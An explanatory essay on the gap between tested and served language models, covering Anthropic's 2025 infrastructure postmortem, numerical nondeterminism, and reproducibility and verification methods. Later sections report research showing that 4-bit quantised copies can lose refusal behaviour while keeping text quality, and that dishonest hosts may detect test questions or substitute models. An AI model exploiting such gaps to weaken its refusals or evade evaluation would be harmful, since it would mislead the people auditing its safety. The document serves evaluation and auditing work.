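No formal proof covers a language model as large as Anthropic's Claude, so its developers rely on testing. Like a proof, a test result may not hold for the system that users receive. In August and September 2025, some users received a system that differed from the one that had passed the tests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse and attributes all of them to the infrastructure that serves the model.

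Anthropic offers Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so the same model runs as several programs. Anthropic holds these programs to "strict equivalence standards", but its stated aim is responses of the same quality, not identical outputs. The postmortem gives no numerical tolerance like the ones Valot and colleagues set for their helicopter networks.

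### Three overlapping faults

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Wrong selection of likely tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) |

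The routing error sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got worse answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The share of requests misrouted never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock or 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

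A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the corrupted output by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes Anthropic's notice from the time and calculates that the problem lasted 56.5 hours on Opus 4.1.

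### How the likeliest token disappeared

The remaining fault involved a compiler and began with a rounding problem. To write text, Claude computes a probability for every possible next token. It keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a total probability of, typically, 99% or 99.9%, then picks one of them at random according to their probabilities. Finding the most likely tokens requires sorting the probabilities, which are on different chips because the model is too large for one.

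In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU program sometimes lost the likeliest token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. It happened like this:

1. Claude computes the probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits.
2. The TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits, so the compiler, XLA, can make the program faster by raising some operations to 32 bits. A setting that is on by default allows this.
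3. Operations that should have agreed on the likeliest token ran at different precisions and disagreed.
4. The likeliest token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

An invented example shows how extra precision can do this. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.4004. One operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4010. Another keeps only the tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4010, so it drops the most likely token, which has a 16-bit probability of 0.4004.

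Anthropic's engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, they deployed code that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in "approximate top-k", a fast routine for finding the likeliest tokens. The routine should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens it returns, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations its results were completely wrong.

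The fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before and after the routine, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on a CPU, so a test there would have missed the fault. Anthropic switched to an exact version of the routine, which had become much more efficient, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. It accepted a small loss of efficiency from these changes.

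One of the two problems with the most likely token arose when the compiler raised the precision, which it was allowed to do, and neither precision was wrong by itself. The other was an ordinary bug in approximate top-k, which no allowance for rounding would have covered.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the system themselves, and new versions go to a small group of users first. Anthropic writes that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", and gives several reasons:

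- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not spoil the final answer.
- The evaluations were noisy, and Anthropic relied on them too heavily.
- Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

A benchmark could have revealed little about the routing error in its early weeks. If a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and all those answers were wrong, the score would fall by only about 0.6 points. A test that bypassed the production routing would show no fall.

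Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating complaints. Continuous evaluation seems the most important of these changes because it tests the routing, compiler and chips used to serve real requests. It still needs many samples to detect a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

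A second set of complaints, in March and April 2026, had causes outside the model and the code that runs it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one was a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of a session, instead of just once, when a user returned after an hour's break. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and an internal experiment and a change to the display then made it hard to reproduce. Another cause was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

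Anthropic's response included having more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of the version for testing new features.

### Eighty answers to one prompt

Even a server without faults can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

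The same request can give different results on a GPU server mainly because the batch size varies with how many other people are using the server. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum for a different request. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the library splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Another common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched in every bit.

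A rounding difference can change which token a model chooses when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at a point where two runs diverged. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the runs choose different tokens, each continues from its own text. A model that reasons at length before answering has thousands of chances to diverge.

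Yuan and colleagues ran four models, always choosing the most likely token, in 12 settings that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across these settings on two sets of maths problems.

| Model | AIME, bfloat16 | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
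| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 is less alarming than it looks because AIME has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. The text of its answers varied much more. In bfloat16, its answers to over 90% of the MATH500 problems diverged at some point between settings, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

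The choice of software can affect results more than the batch does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares six programs for running language models on a set of school maths problems. On one type of GPU, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 73.31% and 84.76%. One program, Ollama, accounts for most of that gap; the other five were within 1.2 points of each other. A distilled DeepSeek model ranged from 61.71% to 78.92%, and still varied by 5.6 points without Ollama. Rounding may not be the only cause of gaps this large, since such programs can also differ in their default settings.

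### Does the batch change what a model refuses?

A safety evaluation often measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, repeated such tests at different batch sizes, always selecting the most likely token. On three small models, automatic scoring found a changed result in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of tests of general ability. Most of that difference, which had suggested that refusals were unusually fragile, disappeared when Kadadekar read 63 of the changed answers and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. That implies a rate of about 0.16% for the safety tests.

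A larger study of 15 models found that safety results did not generally change more often than others. Changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. The rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% depending on the model, and models whose text changed most with the batch also changed most in what they refused. Batching therefore seems a minor risk for most models, though a service with millions of requests a day would still give many changed answers. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the exact batch setting and software in use, but checking the effects of quantisation first because they are much larger.

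### Safety tests on quantised copies

People often run open-weight models as 4-bit copies, which someone other than the original developer may have made. A copy can pass a quick check of general quality even when it has lost much of its safety training. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 51 combinations of a model and a number format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 8 points higher than the original on a standard measure of text quality.

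Seven of the nine came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the refusal rate, as judged by a language model, by more than 3 points. The largest models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantisation can also make a model refuse more. The study compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies on the same prompts:

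- *Qwen2.5-3B:* in a test that makes refusals easier to bypass, harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to a judging model. Human labels gave a larger but less precise increase of 19.4 points.
- *Llama-3.2-3B:* the copy complied with 34.8% of prompts written to get around refusals, compared with 45.0% for the original. It wasn't better at recognising harm, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.
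- *Qwen3-4B:* neither test showed a significant change.

To see how much of this was noise, Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the originals. In the test that makes refusals easier to bypass, the judged result changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points. One changed answer is therefore poor evidence that a copy is less safe, and the evaluator has to compare rates over many prompts.

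Kaya then asked whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise of the same size, had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the estimated effect. At half the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its general ability was almost unchanged. The effect depends on the particular errors a method makes, so neither the number of bits nor a measure of quality can replace a safety test of the copy.

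### Hosted copies

Someone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company may not know which version they are getting. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 23 hosts that offered the same DeepSeek models. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and co-workers of nine companies hosting Llama models in 2024. For 11 of the 31 services they tested, the outputs followed a different distribution from those of Meta's original weights. Quantisation, other software or a different model could explain the difference, but an auditor can't tell which from the outputs alone.

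Rounding makes such audits harder because an honest host with different hardware can change token probabilities, as can a host that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. *From Models to Services* also cites work showing that tests based on the text alone need many queries.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares a hosted model with a trusted reference in two ways. Repeating the same short requests measures the average deviation, and generating long texts shows whether the service sometimes deviates much more than usual. Across seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models, neither measure was closely related to accuracy on a set of hard science questions. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, versions with large occasional deviations had lower pass rates as exposure to the service increased. Seven services are too few to establish a cause. If the pattern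 is real, a service could pass a short question-and-answer benchmark and still be unreliable for long tasks.

A dishonest host can also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines resellers of access to commercial models and warns that a safety study run through an unverified service may have tested a different model from the one it names.

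### Making results independent of the batch

An operator can remove the effect of the batch with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote these kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in a language model that involve long sums.

In attention, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens. If there are 1,000 of them, an ordinary kernel might split the sum into four parts of 250 when the server is quiet, but into fewer, larger parts when it is busy. The batch-invariant kernel uses parts of 256 whatever the load, which gives three full parts and one of 232. For matrix multiplication, the batch-invariant kernels divide the work the same way for all batch sizes, which makes them about 20% slower than Nvidia's library.

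With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with standard kernels and 42 with batch-invariant ones, after some improvement to the attention kernel. Kadadekar also tried batch-invariant kernels on 55 tests whose results had seemed to depend on the batch. When the tests were repeated, 22 of the results changed again with standard kernels, and none changed with batch-invariant ones.

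LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a widely used serving program. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that engineers have to rewrite the kernels as chips and models change, and that a fixed order prevents the software from adapting to the load. It proposes adding a checking step only for requests that need repeatable answers, so that other requests avoid the overhead.

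Batch-invariant kernels don't make different chips produce the same results. Yuan and colleagues address this with LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. Running everything in 32 bits takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16, and LayerCast saves about a third of that memory. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. However, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that three types of Nvidia GPU still compute different scores under LayerCast. The chosen tokens usually match only because the differences are too small to change which token scores highest. The paper's method, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition inside the kernel for all of these GPUs, with less slowdown.

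*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) notes that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". Repeatable results would have made Anthropic's compiler fault easier to investigate, but they wouldn't have prevented it.

### Accepting results within a tolerance

*TAO* takes the opposite approach. It lets each provider use its own hardware and kernels, and accepts a result if every operation is within a stated error limit. The procedure has four stages:

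1. The model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the graph of operations, along with an error limit for each operation.
2. A provider runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of the input and output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.
3. Anyone can rerun the model and object if the outputs differ by too much. The provider then splits the graph into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output is outside its limit. They repeat this until one operation is left. With 4,096 operations and eight parts per round, it takes four rounds.
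4. A check on that single operation settles the dispute.

A limit can be a proven worst-case bound on rounding, like the bound for a sum in the first section, or it can be based on measurements of how much each operation's results differ between several types of GPU. For language models and similar networks, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. When the researchers altered intermediate results to change the output of the language model Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of their attacks got past the proven bounds, and none got past the measured limits. But the measured limits are not proven, so a committee has to vote on whether an operation met them, and most of its members must be honest.

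Running Qwen3-8B with the necessary records took only 0.3% longer. That figure excludes checking, which requires a challenger to rerun the model on comparable hardware. The tests also used 32-bit arithmetic, whereas much of the industry runs language models in 16 bits, where the error limits would have to be wider. A limit on numerical error also doesn't limit how much the text can differ. If two tokens have probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, a permitted error can change which one the model outputs.

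Outsiders couldn't use TAO on Claude without access to its weights. Anthropic could make similar comparisons internally, checking each operation on a TPU against a trusted version. That would probably have exposed the fault in the approximate top-k routine, whose results were far outside any reasonable tolerance. But the fault sometimes changed when engineers switched on debugging tools, so recording the intermediate results might have hidden it.
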